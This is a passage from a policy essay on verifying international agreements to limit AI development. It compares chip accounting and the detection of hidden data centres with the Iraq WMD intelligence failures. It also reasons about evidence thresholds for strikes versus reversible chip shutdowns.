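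*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power of chips per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. A hidden site that replaced its chips after two years could therefore do about two and a half times as much computation without using more power.

This progress could also weaken an agreement to pause AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal for the United States and China to pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project will need less time to catch up with the most advanced permitted models, even if it starts just as far behind. An intelligence estimate that a secret project would need three years to catch up, even if correct when the pause began, could be much too long by the middle of it.

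### Fifty thousand missing chips

Inspectors could draw up a material balance for AI chips, as UN inspectors did for Iraq's weapons. If a country declared a million chips and inspectors found only 950,000, the other 50,000, or 5 per cent, would be unaccounted for.

If each missing chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a secret project uses 40 per cent of that speed over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the total is:

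50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about eight times the estimate for GPT-4, and may be too low. Epoch AI lists the H100's top speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most leading developers use for training. At that speed, the missing chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Comparison | Size | What 50,000 missing H100s could do in 90 days |
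|---|---|---|
| Lowest proposed ban | 10²⁴ operations | About 310 times the limit |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations | About 15 times as many operations |
| Highest proposed ban | 10²⁷ operations | About a third of the limit |
| Largest run expected around late 2027 | About 2.5 million H100s | Only 2 per cent as many chips |

The last comparison uses a projection in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that assumes training runs will keep growing at their past rate. A government that feared any model more powerful than GPT-4 would find the gap alarming, but one that worried only about the most advanced systems might think 50,000 chips too few to matter.

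Neither government would know whether a secret project existed. The owner might have thrown away broken chips, sold some without recording it, counted a shipment twice or left crates in a warehouse. Even if all 50,000 chips worked, someone would have to connect and power them before using them to train a large model.

Real chip records have a gap of about the same proportion. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think many of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced as well, which would leave on the order of a million, or about 5 per cent, unaccounted for. Many may belong to small companies that nobody has investigated.

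If innocent countries often have such gaps in their chip counts, finding one should hardly change the estimated chance of a secret project. Suppose an official puts that chance at 10 per cent. A country with a secret project would show a gap of at least 5 per cent nine times in ten, and a country without one would show such a gap six times in ten because of poor records. Finding the gap should raise the official's estimate only to 0.09/0.63, or about 14 per cent. A perfect count would not clear the country either, because the country could train the forbidden model on chips it had declared.

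The gap is more useful as a guide to where to look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 50,000 would use about 65 megawatts. A single site of that size would normally be visible from space. An owner could split the chips among fifty sites, each too small to stand out, but would then have to coordinate training over long distances. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to become easier as developers learn to train models over slower connections.

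### Would analysts repeat the errors of 2002?

Each of the main mistakes about Iraq has a plausible AI version, but some of the matches are closer than others.

| Mistake about Iraq | Possible mistake about AI | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Treating rocket tubes as centrifuge parts | Treating chips for a commercial service as preparation for a forbidden model | Close, but chips are harder to interpret |
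| Treating missing records as hidden weapons | Treating missing chips as a secret data centre | Very close for existing chips; less so for new ones |
| Relying on Curveball | Relying on one employee of an AI company | Partial |
| Treating concealment as guilt | Treating commercial secrecy as guilt | Close, but secrecy is even weaker evidence |

Engineers could compare Iraq's aluminium tubes with the Nasser 81 rocket and find that the dimensions matched. Measuring a chip would not reveal what its buyer meant to do with it, because the same model suits both permitted and forbidden AI projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

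Missing chips are much like Iraq's missing bombs, because in both cases the number missing is calculated from a discrepancy between records, and nobody has seen the objects. But governments have a better chance of preventing such discrepancies with new chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, although that would not find the ones already sold.

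An employee who reported a secret project could be as unreliable as Curveball. The employee might want money or asylum, or might misunderstand another team's experiment. But an employee could also bring code or training records for specialists to test, whereas Curveball offered mainly a story. The specialists would have to check for forgery, as the Niger papers showed. Reports from several agencies would add nothing if they all came from the same employee.

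Secrecy is especially weak evidence in the AI industry because law-abiding companies also protect their designs and models from competitors and spies. Suppose 95 per cent of forbidden projects refuse to let foreigners examine their work, but so do 90 per cent of permitted ones. A refusal would then raise the probability that a project is forbidden from 10 per cent to only about 10.5 per cent. Refusing an inspection designed to protect the company's secrets would be stronger evidence.

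### What proving the absence of a secret run would take

To show that it had not trained a forbidden model, a country would have to account for its chips and how it had used them. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres, including any the country was renting abroad.

Work at declared sites is easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest putting every AI chip in a monitored data centre, with cameras, power measurements and inspectors on site. Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters built into the chips and methods that would let a company prove facts about its work without revealing its code or data. These measures would have to be in place before the suspected run, since a meter cannot record work done before it was installed.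 Otherwise, inspectors would have to rely on the company's own logs.

For undeclared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends inspecting suspicious buildings, examining the records of companies that supply data centres, and using infrared images to look for heat. It also suggests that inspectors could compare a data centre with its plans to check for a hidden room full of chips, much as the IAEA checks the designs of nuclear plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, but warns that some methods of finding underground construction can't distinguish a data centre from anything else. Power records would also fail to reveal a site with its own generator, possibly a reactor like those on aircraft carriers.

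Finding nothing is stronger evidence against a large secret project than against a small one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a secret project exists, and inspectors search for it in three independent ways. If each search would miss a cluster of 100,000 chips 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time, and finding nothing would reduce the probability of a project from 20 per cent to under 1 per cent. If the project needed only 1,000 chips and each search would miss it 90 per cent of the time, the probability would fall only to about 15 per cent. Finding nothing would be even weaker evidence if one hiding place could defeat all three searches.

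Inspectors can hope to rule out a very large secret training run, but not every dangerous one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models come to need less computing, finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. An agreement that demanded complete proof that no secret project existed would put its members in Iraq's position, unable to clear themselves even when they were telling the truth.

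### Does a faster race justify acting on less evidence?

An August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers criticises MAIM, arguing that the United States and China cannot watch each other's AI work well enough for threats of sabotage to be safe. It says chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because a new algorithm might matter more. It adds that the work is spread over many companies and sites, and that spying on it could provoke a crisis.

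The commentary's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms, and R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. This is good evidence that analysts can misjudge a company by counting its chips, but weaker evidence that a company could build superintelligence unnoticed.

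The commentary also warns that a breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to understand it. A frightened government would then have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking at once. If each side expected the other to attack, both would have a reason to strike first.

A government that accepted weaker evidence when it had less time would attack more innocent projects. It would also give its rival more reason to fear an attack and to act on weaker evidence itself.

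Agreeing on access in advance would make more difference. In the earlier example, an immediate strike had an expected loss of 20, while waiting for inspectors had an expected loss of 5 + 27r, where r was the chance that the window closed before they reported. If governments begin negotiating access only when a crisis starts, r might be 0.8. Waiting would have an expected loss of 26.6, and striking would look better. If inspectors are already there and can report within days, r might be 0.1 even with the AI project moving just as fast, and the expected loss from waiting would fall to 7.7.

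Inspectors have access only to the sites they know about, though, and a government can expel them. Expelling them would at least warn its rival, as it would have done at Osirak. The commentary also mentions a possible breakthrough within "minutes, hours, or days". No government could rely on inspectors finishing in minutes, or on deciding to attack and carrying out the attack in that time. If governments believe that progress could be that fast, they need limits on chips or computing that take effect long before the breakthrough. Such limits would also restrict many harmless projects, so they would be easier to justify as rules for everyone than as grounds for bombing one country.

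### Where the nuclear comparison fails

An air strike can destroy a reactor, but an AI model may survive the destruction of the data centre where it was trained, because it is a set of files and its owner may have copies elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a rival might steal the model and so keep up without an attack, and that a country could rebuild its data centres or move its training to other sites.

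The ability to copy a model also changes the deadline for an attack. Begin wanted to bomb Osirak before the reactor started operating because he feared fallout. A data centre doesn't become radioactive when it starts working, so an attacker could wait while training was under way. The best opportunity to attack would end once the owner had finished the model and stored a copy somewhere safe. The project would also be much harder to detect by then, because a copy can be stored without visible infrastructure such as cooling towers.

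However skilled its scientists are, a country needs fissile material to build a nuclear weapon. Inspectors with a perfect count of its uranium would therefore at least know whether it had the material for a bomb. AI developers, by contrast, can make progress through software alone, using chips they already have, so inspectors could count every chip and still miss an important advance.

The most likely targets of an attack on AI projects have nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Syria did not have. But AI gives governments one better option than they had at Osirak. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that when inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator should switch them off while inspectors verify that they stay off. If the suspicion proves wrong, the operator can switch them on again, and the company will have lost time and money but nobody will have been killed.

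A response that can be undone needs less evidence. In the earlier formula, a wrongful strike caused a loss of 40 and leaving a real project alone caused a loss of 60, so the threshold was 0.4. If wrongly switching off the chips causes a loss of only 4, and a shutdown stops a real project as well as a strike would, the threshold falls to 4/64, or about 0.06. A government could then reasonably ask for a shutdown on a suspicion far too weak to justify an attack. But the other country would have to agree to the arrangement beforehand, and it would work only for chips that inspectors had already found.
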